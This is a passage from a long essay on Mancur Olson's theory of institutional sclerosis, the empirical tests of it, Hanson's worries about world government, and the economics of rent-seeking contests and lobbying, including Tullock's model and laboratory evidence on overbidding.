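A group that earns a third of a country's income also has few opponents strong enough to stop it, whether it is a royal house or, one day, a dominant AI firm. Olson's autocrat has the broadest stake in his country and still takes half its income. The best reply is that broad groups can compete with each other. Two large parties that alternate in office both have reason to care about general prosperity, because governments like to run for re-election on a good economic record. Olson admitted that they may also buy a majority's votes with other people's money.

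Rivalry between broad groups does not always help. Calmfors noted that where a few very large unions bargain side by side, each may worry more about falling behind the others, which weakens wage restraint. Unions that compete for the same members may also try to win them with bigger raises. Rivalry between political parties works better because voters can dismiss a government that has made them poorer, whereas a union that wins bigger raises than its rivals may gain members even if the economy suffers.

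Finally, a broad group may become narrow. The share of OECD workers in a union fell from almost 30% in 1985 to 16% in 2018, according to Job Market Monitor's *Collective Bargaining* (2019). If members earned average pay and acted as one body, the loss to the economy they could tolerate for each euro they gained would have risen from about €3.30 to €6.25. A union that expects to keep shrinking also has less reason to wait for the benefits of restraint, as does a ruler who expects to lose power.

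Many unions reach beyond their members, because in much of Europe their agreements also cover workers who never joined. Cazes, Garnero and Touzet report that this coverage has also declined. Co-ordinated bargaining can make up for some of the lost breadth, but it depends on strong organisations of both workers and employers. Calmfors doubted that it would last under the euro while unions were declining and bargaining was moving to individual firms. Narrow groups can survive without such arrangements, and Olson believed that a stable country accumulates more of them every decade.

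## Institutional sclerosis: the theory and its tests

Olson turned that belief into a theory of economic growth in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He argued that stable societies slowly accumulate distributional coalitions, and that these hold back growth. Distributional coalitions are organised groups that seek a larger share of society's income rather than a larger total. Olson called this condition institutional sclerosis, and he set out the argument as nine implications of his earlier work on groups.

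### Why coalitions accumulate

A large group organises only when somebody finds a way to reward members or penalise people who stay out, and Olson thought this took luck and an able leader. His favourite example, given in Resources' *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, was Jimmy Hoffa, who later led the American truck drivers' union. When a load of ripe strawberries reached a warehouse on a hot day and had to leave for the shops at once, the young Hoffa used the moment to organise the workers.

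Most groups wait a long time for such a moment. But once an organisation exists, its officers want to keep their jobs, and the devices that attracted members also keep them. A country therefore gains more organisations than it loses, unless war or revolution destroys them. This is Olson's second implication, and much of the theory depends on it.

Small groups organise sooner, so they have disproportionate power in a young society. The imbalance shrinks as larger groups catch up but never disappears, because some groups, such as taxpayers, may never organise. Olson concluded that no country could reach an efficient outcome by having all its groups bargain with one another.

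Groups that campaign for faster growth are especially rare. Heckelman (2007) points out in *Explaining the Rain* that growth is itself a collective good. A group that pushes for it pays for the whole campaign but receives only a small share of the benefit, while a group that wins a tariff keeps most of the gain.

### How coalitions slow an economy

Olson next claims that coalitions lower total income and make politics more divisive. He compares them to wrestlers in a china shop, who "destroy more than they carry away". Encompassing groups are a partial exception, since they bear much of the damage themselves.

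Coalitions also decide slowly, because their members have to agree first and then bargain with other coalitions. If a change needs the consent of ten groups, and each independently agrees 90% of the time, it goes through only about 35% of the time. Coalitions fix prices more often than quantities. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) explains that members can easily see what a rival charges but not how much it sells. When demand falls, a fixed price stays the same until everyone agrees on a new one, so sales fall instead.

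The seventh implication is that coalitions slow growth by delaying the adoption of new technology and the movement of workers and capital to better uses, since many of them have a stake in existing arrangements. Butler (2013), in *State Development, Institutional Flexibility and Long-Run Economic Growth*, quotes an example from the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey. In the 1840s Bordeaux demanded a break in the planned railway from Paris to Madrid so that passengers would need its porters, cabs and hotels, an argument every town on the route could have made.

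One of the nine implications reprinted in Thingfinder's blog post *Distributional coalitions slow down a society's capacity to adopt new technologies* (2014) is that once a coalition is big enough to succeed, it becomes exclusive and tries to limit differences of income and values among its members. It excludes newcomers because they would dilute the gains, as the Dublin taxi drivers understood.

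Finally, Olson expected regulation and government to become more complex. Marginal Revolution applies this to the journalist Ezra Klein's account of parklets, small public spaces built in former parking places. Officials considered fire safety, disabled access and the transport agency's lost revenue. Their answers were reasonable, but nearly everyone disliked the combined result. Klein attributed this largely to officials' fear of blame, so the case illustrates the slowness Olson predicted but doesn't show that coalitions caused it.

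Coalitions can lower a country's income without permanently slowing its growth. Suppose each new privilege permanently lowers national income by 0.05%, and coalitions win 20 of them a year. This reduces annual growth by one percentage point, but only while coalitions keep winning new privileges. If the total number of privileges levels off, growth recovers, though income remains lower than it might have been. Growth stays slow only if existing coalitions also keep obstructing new technology. A very old society might therefore be poorer than it could be and still grow at a normal rate, which complicates any test that compares age with growth.

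### Miracles, Britain and the American states

Olson's best-known evidence was the recovery of the countries that lost the Second World War. Dictatorship and Allied occupation had destroyed the old interest groups in Germany and Japan, he argued, and some of the organisations that replaced them were relatively encompassing. Britain had gone longest without invasion or revolution, and after the war it grew far more slowly than Germany or Japan. Butler gives these average annual growth rates, from data by the economic historian Angus Maddison:

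| Country | 1947–72 | 1972–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| West Germany | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| Italy | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| United States | 2.2% | 1.5% |

At 8.2% a year, output rises about sevenfold in 25 years. At 2.4% it does not quite double.

Olson rejected the idea that the British were less industrious, because Britain had led the world in growth during its Industrial Revolution. Greenspun (2009), in *How Rich Countries Die*, describes a sharper test by the economist Peter Murrell, who compared old and new industries in Britain and West Germany. Coalitions take time to form, so a new industry should have fewer of them. The gap in growth between new and old industries was significantly larger in Britain, as Olson's theory predicts. Comparing industries within each country removes the effect of anything that influences the whole economy equally, such as the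 climate or the exchange rate.

Murrell also found that 51% of the associations existing in Britain in 1971 were more than thirty years old, against 37% in France, 24% in West Germany and 19% in Japan. But Butler reports that Unger and van Waarden, who counted associations in nine countries, found more and older associations in the defeated Axis countries than in the victorious ones. If they are right, the war did not eliminate old associations as thoroughly as Olson believed. The findings may differ because the researchers counted different countries and organisations, but disagreement about the theory's central historical case is a serious weakness.

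Within the United States, Olson compared the states, which share a currency, a federal government and most of their laws. Older states had more union members and slower growth, and states with more union members had slower income growth. He counted a state's age from the date it joined the Union, except in the South. There he counted from the end of the Civil War in 1865, reasoning that defeat and the federal reconstruction that followed had rebuilt the region's institutions.

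The South fits Olson's theory awkwardly, because if defeat had cleared away its coalitions, it should have boomed in the 1870s as West Germany did in the 1950s. Instead it remained the poorest region of the country well into the twentieth century, and the growth that Olson measured took place in the 1960s. Rosser (2007), in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view*, notes that the strong relationship between a state's age and its growth appeared when Olson set the Confederate states aside. In a 1983 address on the South, Olson added transport and the region's social peculiarities to his explanation. These additions make his account more believable, but they also imply that time since the last upheaval could not explain the South's history alone.

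### How old is a country?

Tests across countries need a starting date for each country. In *A Statistical Test of Olson's Model* (1983), Kwang Choi, a student of Olson's, supplied an index of sclerosis that others borrowed. Choi took the dates from the historian Cyril Black, who had divided each country's development into phases. The index starts when modernising leaders consolidated their power, and assumes that a country had no sclerosis before then. A country's score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off.

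Butler complains that several of Black's dates look arbitrary, and that Black treated similar events differently. Black has independence begin the second phase in the United States but the third in Norway. Black dates the start of Denmark's consolidation of leadership to 1807 because Denmark entered the Napoleonic Wars. Black starts the last phase in 1945 in France and Britain but two or three years later in Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands, without explaining why.

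Researchers also disagree about how to measure a country's institutional age. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson objected that institutions do not start out perfectly flexible. He proposed that flexibility rises and then falls, peaking at the start of Black's third phase (1832 for Britain). Butler thinks the rise should start in that year, and puts the peak where the share of adults with the vote was growing fastest, because that is when most people gained the means to organise. One can also date British stability from 1688. The choice among these starting points changes Britain's age by a century or more.

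Another problem is that the index resembles a measure of early modernisation. Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, found a correlation of -0.75 between Choi's sclerosis scores and an index of the years in which countries modernised, so countries that modernised earlier tended to have higher scores. These countries also tend to be rich, and rich countries may grow slowly for reasons unrelated to coalitions.

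### What the tests found

Lane and Ersson tried to separate these explanations for the OECD countries from 1960 onwards. Growth varied far more from year to year within a country than it did between countries. A slow-moving trait such as age cannot account for the yearly changes, so they used long-run averages. Even these were unstable. The correlation between countries' growth in 1961–70 and in 1971–83 was only 0.52, so growth in the earlier period accounts for about 27% of the differences between countries in the later one.

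They then asked how well each country's income level in 1957 predicted its later growth. Poorer countries grew faster, but starting income explained less than half of the variation in growth. Adding Choi's index improved the prediction considerably, and the index mattered more than starting income. The result held when they controlled for the size of the service sector, government spending and several other political factors.

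This is substantial support for the idea that age matters, but weaker support for Olson's explanation of why. Lane and Ersson found only slight links between trade unions and growth, and almost none in the later period. They wondered what institutional sclerosis consisted of if union strength and wealth did not account for it. They also reported the complaint that defenders of the theory could always save it by adding a special hypothesis. For instance, if a country had powerful unions and fast growth, defenders could classify its unions as encompassing.

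The evidence from the American states is less favourable to Olson's theory. Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age* (1988), replaced his data from the 1960s with a panel covering the twentieth century. They found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly, other things being equal. Younger states also tended to have larger governments, the reverse of what one might expect if older states had more lobbies.

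Migration caused much of the difficulty. When people move from New York to California, total income falls in New York and rises in California. Some may move because coalitions have closed off jobs in the older state, which would support Olson, and others for the climate. Oates and Wallis could get a result in Olson's favour only by attributing all population movements to the forces he described. Their long panel is a harder test than a single decade, so it casts real doubt on Olson's original regressions.

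Political scientists tried replacing age with better measures of interest groups. Virginia Gray and David Lowery did this for the American states and found effects quite different from those Olson predicted. In the 1989 exchange *How Much Do Interest Groups Influence State Economic Growth*, Brace, Cohen and colleagues argued over whether the model had left out important causes of growth. A Purdue study of the fifty states in the late 1980s, *Special interest groups, political parties, and economic growth in the United States*, found that business groups were the most numerous and powerful, and that states with more of them had fewer policies that harm growth. A chamber of commerce may well lobby for better roads, for example, but Olson's theory does not readily account for such groups unless they are very broad.

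By 1987 Pryor had concluded in *Testing Olson* that researchers were far from a satisfactory test of the theory, mainly because they lacked good measures of how strong and how encompassing interest groups were. Twenty years later Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works and judged that they generally, though not universally, supported the theory. Support did not depend systematically on the method, the kind of publication or whether the authors were American or European.

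That summary of the literature is fair, but it supports the theory less strongly than it seems to. Heckelman notes that only a handful of studies directly tested whether stable societies accumulate groups. The rest mostly linked groups to growth, or linked stability to growth without directly examining the coalitions. Many independent studies also followed Olson's set-up, so they could share a flaw in how he dated a society's age and would not then count as separate confirmations.

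Direct counts of groups avoid the dating problem. Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007), in *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, counted interest groups in 86 countries at two points in time. Countries with more groups grew more slowly, and the link appeared in both capital accumulation and productivity, as a theory about blocked technology would predict. However, a count gives a national union federation the same weight as a tiny trade association, although Olson expected them to behave quite differently.

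The same researchers found a possible benefit of interest groups. *Special-Interest Groups and Volatility* (Wilson, Coates and Heckelman, 2007) found, in a sample of 108 countries, that growth fluctuates less where there are more groups. *Interest Groups and the "Rise and Decline" of Growth* (Heckelman and Wilson, 2014) reached a similar result with a different statistical method. This may be because groups that can block good changes can also block rash ones. People who fear losing their jobs may accept somewhat slower growth in return for steadier income.

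More recent evidence from rich countries does not fit the theory well. Kenworthy (2009), in *Are Interest Groups the Source of Our Economic Woes*, examined twenty nations since 1973, adjusting growth for the tendency of poorer countries to catch up. He found neither the pattern Olson predicted nor a link between unionisation and slow growth. Butler's results are more favourable. Using the voting-based measure of flexibility for fifteen developed countries from 1880 to 2008, he found that institutional flexibility was associated with faster growth. But France, Italy and Japan gave women the vote in the mid-1940s, so his dates may partly reflect the end of the war.

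Schoefer's *Eurosclerosis at 40* returns to Europe's rigid labour-market institutions as a possible reason why its economies lag behind America's. Interest in such explanations faded as European unemployment fell, but Schoefer argues that the institutions may still matter because they discourage people from changing jobs. If so, the result would be slow productivity growth rather than high unemployment. The paper deals with labour-market rules whatever their origin, so it bears more on Olson's claim about adaptation than on his account of how coalitions multiply.

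### Catch-up growth and reverse causation

The main rival explanation for the post-war miracles is that Germany and Japan had more to rebuild. Suppose a war destroys half of a country's capital and leaves its workers and their skills intact. If capital accounts for a third of income, as textbooks often assume, output falls by about 21%. Because there are now more workers for each remaining machine, the return on adding another rises by nearly 60%. Investment brings unusually fast growth until the country has replaced what it lost.

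Rebuilding alone explains little, however. Recovering that lost output would raise income by 26%, or a little under 1% a year over 25 years, while West Germany outgrew Britain by 3.3 points a year. The stronger version of the rival theory adds borrowed technology. A country can copy machines and methods already developed elsewhere, and the further it is behind the leader, the more it has to copy. Japan, which was poorest, should then grow fastest, and growth should slow as the gap closes.

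The slowdown after 1972 fits this account well. Olson's supporters can attribute it to newly forming coalitions, but in Britain these had supposedly taken well over a century to develop. In Lane and Ersson's figures for 1961–83, West Germany was already in the slowest group, alongside Britain. The fastest were Greece, Japan, Portugal, Spain and Turkey, all of which started out poor. Several had also lived under dictatorship or occupation, so the effects of institutional age and initial poverty are hard to separate in a small sample.

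Still, catch-up does not fully explain Britain's slow growth, because the United States was ahead of every European economy and Britain had technology to copy too. Catch-up theory predicts which countries have the chance to catch up, and Olson's theory may help to explain which of them do. Murrell's comparison of old and new industries is the best evidence for this, since a general shortage of capital would not obviously hold back one kind of British industry more than the other.

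Causation could also run from growth to coalitions. A declining industry has more reason to ask for protection than a thriving one, so slow growth may produce lobbies. Rich countries can afford more associations and, having less to copy, grow more slowly. Either process would link more groups to slower growth even if the groups did no harm. The same problem arises with government size. According to Sobel and Clark, in *Interest Group Activity and Government Growth*, economists have used group pressure to explain the overall growth of government, but a government that hands out more money also gives groups more reason to form. The abstract of the later version of the 86-country study, reprinted in Lewis's *Costs and Benefits* (2011), describes the study's counts as a way to reduce such identification problems, though two observations per country can reduce them only to a limited extent.

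Among rich countries, stability seems to have gone with slower growth in the decades after the war, but much of this probably reflects catch-up growth. There is better evidence that coalitions obstruct adaptation in particular industries than that a nation's age determines its growth.

### Shocks and open markets

On Olson's theory, growth is fastest when an upheaval has destroyed the old coalitions and people expect lasting order to follow. He did not recommend war as a cure for sclerosis, and repeated upheaval would not work, because constant instability creates new opportunities for rent-seeking.

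Olson's peaceful remedy was a wider market. Suppose a town guild charges €13 for cloth that costs €10 to make. Village weavers could sell the same cloth for €11, including transport, but town law keeps them out. If a national government abolishes the barrier, the guild has to cut its price or lose its customers. To restore the barrier, it would have to lobby a distant capital where it has no allies, and organising on that scale takes time. In the 1995 paper *The varieties of eurosclerosis*, Olson developed the idea of jurisdictional integration, in which regions join a larger unit. His examples included the German customs union of 1834, Japan after the Meiji restoration of 1867–68, and the European Common Market in the 1960s.

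Europe tried a similar approach again after the stagnation of the early 1980s, by creating a single market. The National Bank of Belgium's *Eurosclerosis 2.0* credits the single market and stricter limits on state subsidies with lifting the European economy out of most of its troubles. Central banks tend to favour the single market, but the mechanism is the one Olson described.

When Olson's book appeared, Margaret Thatcher's government was breaking the power of the groups he had blamed for Britain's decline, without an invasion or a revolution. Between 1995 and 2004 Britain's economy grew by 2.5% a year and Germany's by 1.2%. Rosser argues that Britain, Olson's main example, undercut his claim that stagnation is inevitable in a stable democracy. It did less damage to the claim that strong coalitions slow growth, which Thatcher's supporters would have endorsed. Olson had hoped that people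 would learn to recognise the problem and that governments would then repeal special-interest laws. But voters have little reason to study such laws, because a single vote almost never decides an election.

### A polity with no rival

Opening a market weakens special-interest coalitions by exposing them to outside competitors. Each time jurisdictions merge, fewer outside competitors remain, and the coalitions that lost influence can eventually reorganise on the larger scale. Under a single world government, there would be no foreign army to destroy lobbies and no imports to undercut them.

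In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot*, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether a world government would improve with time or become rigid. Biospheres and industries with many competing firms tend to improve, he observes, while other systems become rigid. Large software systems, for example, accumulate connections between parts that were once separate, until every change is expensive and the owners discard the whole program. Older firms grow more slowly, legal codes become tangled, and empires rise and fall. Hanson expects politics under a world government to turn towards internal conflict and rent-seeking as outside competition weakens.

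Unlike Olson's argument, his doesn't depend on coalitions. Software has no lobbyists and still becomes hard to change, so complexity might paralyse an old government even if it kept every coalition out. The parklet case fits this account at least as well as it fits Olson's. But the comparisons are loose. Companies abandon old programs partly because a replacement is cheaper than a repair, and nobody knows whether the same is true of a constitution. Hanson's own example of Justinian, the Roman emperor who had his empire's laws simplified, shows that an old system can be reorganised from within.

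Competition does not stop individual firms or states from ageing. Even in a healthy industry, firms slow down and die, and new ones take their place. Hanson cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged, even though they had rivals. Rivals therefore seem to have replaced ageing states more than they rejuvenated them, and a world government would have no rival to replace it.

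Olson's reciprocal rule suggests that lobbying could become more wasteful under a world government. A trade that earns 1% of a country's income can gain from policies that cost the country up to €100 for each euro the trade receives. If the country produces 5% of the world's income, the trade earns only 0.05% of the world's income, so under a world government it could gain from policies that cost the world up to €2,000 for each euro. But a world government that expected to last would have reason to resist such policies, because it would bear a large share of any loss through its tax revenue. Whether it did resist would depend on its officials, who might care more about votes or avoiding conflict than about revenue.

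One reader of Hanson's blog thought a single government would split into factions and stagnate until resentment led to revolution, so the missing shock would come from inside, though after a long decline and possibly with great harm. Another doubted the premise, because bodies such as the UN and the World Trade Organization have been getting weaker. But Hanson's worry does not depend entirely on a formal government. He points to officials and experts in many countries who already follow similar policies on medicine, aviation and nuclear power and are reluctant to depart from the consensus. If every country makes the same mistake, no country is left to show that something else works better.

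Hanson later decided that decay was not the worst possibility. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he considers futarchy, his proposal that people choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world government of any present form would probably perform too badly to last long, and its failure would be the only natural limit on a badly chosen goal. A futarchy might be competent enough to last. If its goal were to preserve itself while keeping residents content, it could prevent rivals from arising as civilisation gently declined.

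In a world without foreign rivals, new technology could still unsettle coalitions, and AI may do so by making some of the skills they control less scarce. But coalitions would have good reason to ask the government to restrict such technology, and firms could not move to a country without the restrictions.

The most constructive reply to Hanson proposes a central body that would handle threats to the whole planet and guarantee human rights. Smaller units would handle nearly everything else, and they could fail or succeed separately and copy one another. This would preserve the competition that Olson relied on, as long as the units kept the right to differ and people and goods could move between them. The losers in that competition would be the first to object, because an industry undercut by another region would gain from a single worldwide rule. The central body would be the obvious place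 to ask for one.

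## Rent-seeking contests and how much they waste

Olson's theory deals with the damage a privilege does after a group has won it. Competing for the privilege also uses up resources, whether or not the group succeeds. If ten firms hire lobbyists to pursue the same import licence, nine will have paid for nothing. Rent dissipation is the share of a rent's value that competitors use up in trying to win it. Estimates range from almost nothing to more than the whole rent.

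### The size of the prizes

Studies of monopolies and tariffs kept finding tiny losses. The economist Robert Mundell warned that unless somebody re-examined the tools behind these studies, "someone will inevitably draw the conclusion that economics has ceased to be important". Gordon Tullock quoted this warning in his 1967 article, reprinted in 2008 as *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. He showed what the studies had missed, but not how large it was.

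In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, Anne Krueger estimated that government controls in India created 14.6 billion rupees in rents to compete for in 1964, or 7.3% of national income. Import licences accounted for about 70% of these rents.

Anne Krueger estimated the value of Turkey's import licences by comparing prices. A sample of goods imported in 1968 cost 547 million lira at the border and 1,443 million after duties, taxes and landing charges. Wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. If a normal wholesale markup was 50%, the goods should have sold for about 2,165 million, so the licences were worth the other 1,404 million, or about 2.6 times the border price. Imports came to 6% of national income, so at that ratio licences for all of them would have been worth about 15% of national income.

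These figures give the value of the rents, not what people spent to get them. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) says that many articles confuse the two and that the value is only an upper limit on the spending. The post also wrongly gives India's 7.3% as Turkey's. Krueger thought that direct measures of how hard people compete for rents were difficult or impossible to find, so she described how they would compete.

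A count of lobbying expenses would miss most of the waste from competition for licences. Where officials gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could gain by building a factory it did not need. Where they divided licences among all applicants, too many small importers entered the trade, each handling too few goods to be efficient. Where they decided case by case, firms sent people to the capital, moved there or hired officials' relatives.

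Some later researchers simply assumed that people spend as much seeking rents as the rents are worth. On that assumption, Mohammad and Whalley calculated in *Rent Seeking in India* (1984) that rent-seeking cost India 30–45% of its national product in 1980–81. Because the figure is so large, it is important to ask when the assumption is true.

### Posner's case for complete waste

The best-known argument that firms will spend a monopoly's full value competing for it comes from the legal scholar Richard Posner, in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974). He assumed that anyone may compete, so firms keep spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to the expected value of the prize. He also assumed that the cost of competing stays constant, so the people who supply the effort earn no rents. The total spent then equals the value of the monopoly. If ten firms have an equal chance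 of a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000. The winner makes $900,000 and looks very profitable, while most of the cost is in the accounts of the nine losers, which Posner thought might explain why earlier researchers had missed it.

The estimated loss from monopoly is much larger if firms are assumed to spend everything they would gain from a monopoly on getting it. Suppose buyers purchase 100 units at €1 each, and a monopoly raises the price by 6%, which cuts sales to 94 units. The remaining buyers pay an extra €5.64, and the lost purchases cost society about €0.18, which is the only loss the traditional measure counts. If firms spent the whole €5.64 on getting the monopoly, the loss would be €5.82, or 32 times as much. Posner applied this reasoning to an earlier estimate that monopoly cost the United States 0.1% of its national product, and got about 3.4%. He did not trust the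 result, because the original study had identified monopolies by their high profits, and his theory implies that competition for a monopoly uses up those profits.

Posner preferred evidence from individual industries. At the time, the US government set minimum air fares, and studies suggested that regulation had raised fares by about 66%. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on service until their costs rose to match the fares, leaving them with only normal profits. Posner put the social loss at about a fifth of the industry's revenue. Assuming similar losses in half of the regulated sector, he estimated that regulation cost the country 1.7% of national product, compared with 0.6% for monopoly in manufacturing and mining. He called the estimates crude.

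Outsiders often cannot compete for a privilege, although Posner defended his assumption of free entry by noting that anyone can apply for a patent or a television licence. In 1999 the Irish government intended to give most new Dublin taxi licences to people who already had one, so spending money would not have helped most outsiders. His other assumption fails when a few lobbyists have contacts that nobody else can supply. If a former minister charges €50,000 for an hour-long phone call, most of the fee is a transfer to the former minister, and society loses only the hour and whatever the former minister spent to acquire the contacts.

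### Tullock's contest

In 1980 Tullock presented the competition as a game that can be solved. Each of n players decides how much to spend on trying to win a prize worth V, and nobody gets the money back. If player i spends xᵢ, that player's chance of winning is

xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r)

The exponent r measures how strongly spending affects the result. When r is 1, the contest works like a lottery, and a player who buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance of winning. When r is 0, spending makes no difference. As r becomes very large, the highest spender almost always wins. The formula can describe a lawsuit, a patent race, or an election in which rival AI companies back opposing candidates.

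A player who spends x, against rivals whose terms add up to S, can expect to gain V × x^r/(x^r + S) − x. Another euro of spending is worthwhile as long as it adds more than a euro to the first part. The player therefore stops where

r × x^(r−1) × S × V / (x^r + S)² = 1

If all the players are alike, S equals (n − 1)x^r, and each player spends r(n − 1)V/n². Multiplying by n gives the total:

total spending = r(n − 1)V/n

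With a prize of 100 and r = 1, two players spend 25 each. Neither can do better by changing their own spending. For example, a player who raises it to 26 wins about 51% of the time and expects a gain of 24.98 instead of 25. Ten players spend 9 each, or 90 together.

| Players | Total spending when r = ½ | Total spending when r = 1 | Expected gain per player when r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
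| 5 | 40 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 99 | 0.01 |

Posner's result appears in the third column as the number of players grows. When r is ½, even a very large number of players together spend only about half the value of the prize.

The formula assumes that players are identical, decide at the same time and care only about their average winnings. It also requires that r be no greater than n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two players and about 1.11 for ten. If ten players faced an r of 2, the formula would give spending of 18 each for a one-in-ten chance of 100, and each player would do better spending nothing. Cornes and Hartley (2002) point out in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* that players can always stay out. Rational players therefore never spend more in total, on average, than the prize is worth, though they may on some occasions if they choose their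 spending at random.

### Unequal rivals, entry costs and the order of moves

Contests between unequal players waste less. Suppose each euro one firm spends has four times the effect of a euro from its only rival, perhaps because regulators know its staff. With r = 1 and a prize of 100, each firm spends 16, for a total of 32, compared with 50 if the firms were equally effective. The stronger firm wins 80% of the time and expects to gain 64, while the weaker expects to gain 4. With a nine-to-one advantage, total spending would fall to 18. Large firms often have an advantage of this kind, so low spending may mean that one contestant is dominant rather than that the prize is small.

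Cornes and Hartley show that this saving usually disappears in a large contest, because weaker players drop out and strong ones compete with each other. They also ask why a contest with valuable prizes would have only a few players. If entry costs keep others out, those costs belong in the total. With r = 1, each of n equal players expects to gain V/n² before subtracting the cost of entry. If entry costs 4 and the prize is 100, five players can enter and break even. They spend 80 on the contest and 20 on entering, which together equal the prize.

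The result is not always so exact, because the number of players has to be a whole number. If entry costs 12, only two players enter, and they spend 74 in all. But as entry becomes cheaper, the total approaches the full value of the prize, even when r is ½. In that case, contestants spend about half the prize on the contest itself, and their many small entry costs add up to nearly the other half.

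Lobbyists can often see what their rivals have done. In *Optimal sequential contests* (2018), Hinnosaar worked out what happens when players with r = 1 move in turn. With two players, the order makes no difference. With three or more, early players spend heavily to discourage later ones. The later players cut back, but by less than the early players added. For a prize of 100, three players who move at once spend 67 between them, while three who move in turn spend about 36, 26 and 17, a total of 79. Five players moving in turn spend more than 24 players moving at once. If Hinnosaar is right, a government that wants less rent-seeking should keep lobbying efforts hidden from rival lobbyists, the opposite of what disclosure laws do.

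### What people do in the laboratory

Researchers cannot easily observe effort in real contests, so they have tested the theory with volunteers who play for money. In the first such test, in 1989, pairs of people competed for $8. The formula predicted that each would spend $2, but they spent significantly more.

Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, collected 30 studies of contests with r = 1 and found significant overspending in 28 of them, ranging from 10% to 256% above the prediction. The often-cited figure of 72% was the median, although Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, called it an average. In some of the studies, participants lost money on average.

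Overspending, measured against the equilibrium prediction, rises with the number of contestants. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. For a prize of 100, those groups would have spent about 65, 121 and 293 in total.

Participants may make mistakes. A confused person who picks an amount at random will usually spend more if they have more to spend. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four, where the predicted spending was 22.5 each. Those who started with 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who started with 40 spent 21.0. Later analyses of the 30 studies, extended by Modak Chowdhury and Marini (2024) in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, found that overspending first rises and then falls as people start with more money.

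People also like to win. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of participants still paid to compete for it, and those who did tended to spend more on real prizes too. *Strategic thinking in contests* (Bruner, Cox and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which partners sent each other suggested bids and messages explaining them. Messages that stressed winning, along with people's beliefs about what others would bid, best predicted overspending.

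Overconfidence may help to explain why overspending gets worse in larger contests, but it cannot explain the 1989 result. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models players who each overrate the effect of their own effort. If ten players overrate it by 20% and r is 1, the model implies that together they spend 104 on a prize of 100, instead of 90. Two equally overconfident players spend slightly less than the 50 they would otherwise spend, because each thinks they are already ahead.

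Groups also overspend in contests, even though members can leave the spending to their teammates. In *Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025), 222 people competed in teams of three for a prize of 3,000 tokens. When one team took the whole prize, each team spent 1,371 tokens on average, so two teams together spent about 91% of its value. The paper is unclear on whether its prediction of 250 tokens applies to a team or to each member, but the teams spent far more in either case. Suggesting a bid of one token lowered spending when teams shared the prize in proportion to what they spent, but in contests with a single winner, spending was higher with the suggestion than without it.

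Hinnosaar's prediction did badly in the laboratory. In *Contests with sequential moves*, Nelson and Ryvkin (2024) had 333 students compete in groups of three for a prize of 240 points, with 25 rounds per session. The table gives total spending as a share of the prize.

| Order of moves | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 67% | 106% |
| One, then two | 75% | 96% |
| Two, then one | 75% | 92% |
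| One at a time | 79% | 86% |

Spending fell as players saw more of one another's moves, and the pattern was clearer in the later rounds. Players who moved last tended to match high early bids rather than give way, and early players learned to bid less. Enjoyment of winning cannot explain the whole pattern, because it should have raised the early bids too. The experiment does not support the idea that hiding lobbying reduces waste, although real lobbyists, unlike these students, can raise their spending after seeing a rival's move.

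Sheremeta finds that the theory predicts the direction of changes in spending better than the amounts. Spending rises with the prize and the number of rivals, and falls when players are unequal. Group size is an important exception. In almost all experiments on it, larger groups won more often, even where theory predicted otherwise, contrary to Olson's idea that small groups have the advantage. Here too, though, nobody had to organise the groups first.

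### Why real lobbying looks so small

Students in laboratory contests may spend more than the prize is worth, but companies that lobby governments seem to spend almost nothing compared with what they stand to gain. Tullock thought that full dissipation, in which contestants together spend as much as the rents are worth, overpredicted spending, because in many real cases it fell well short of the rents. Economists call this shortfall the Tullock paradox.

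Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder made this puzzle famous in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). American defence firms and their employees gave roughly $13 million to candidates and parties for the 2000 elections, while the government was spending about $134 billion a year on defence contracts. Legal limits did not explain the difference, since most corporate committees gave candidates much less than the law allowed. They also reviewed about 40 studies of how legislators voted. In three out of four cases, contributions had no significant effect or the opposite effect from the one expected. They concluded that most political giving is a form of participation that donors value for its own sake, not an investment.

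The comparison exaggerates the puzzle, because most of a defence contract pays for steel, wages and engineering. But even if only a tenth of the contracts were rent, contributions would be about a thousandth of the rent. With two players and r = 1, the contest formula produces a figure that low only if one player has an advantage of about 2,000 to one. Contributions are also only part of the total. American interest groups spend several times as much on lobbying as their committees give to candidates, and neither figure would include Krueger's idle factories.

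Free riding probably explains some of the rest. Suppose two industries compete for a rule worth 100 to whichever wins, and each consists of ten equal firms that decide separately how much to give. Each firm's share of the prize is 10, so it gives as if the whole prize were worth 10. With r = 1, the two industries then spend 5 in total, whereas two single firms would spend 50.

Another explanation is that each extra euro of rent matters less to people who have already gained a lot. Dickson et al. show that contestants would then compete hard for small rents but spend proportionally less on large ones. This could explain both the overspending in laboratory experiments, where the prizes are small, and the modest spending on real lobbying. The explanation fits individuals better than large companies, whose shareholders have little reason to value the second million much less than the first.

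### Measured returns to lobbying

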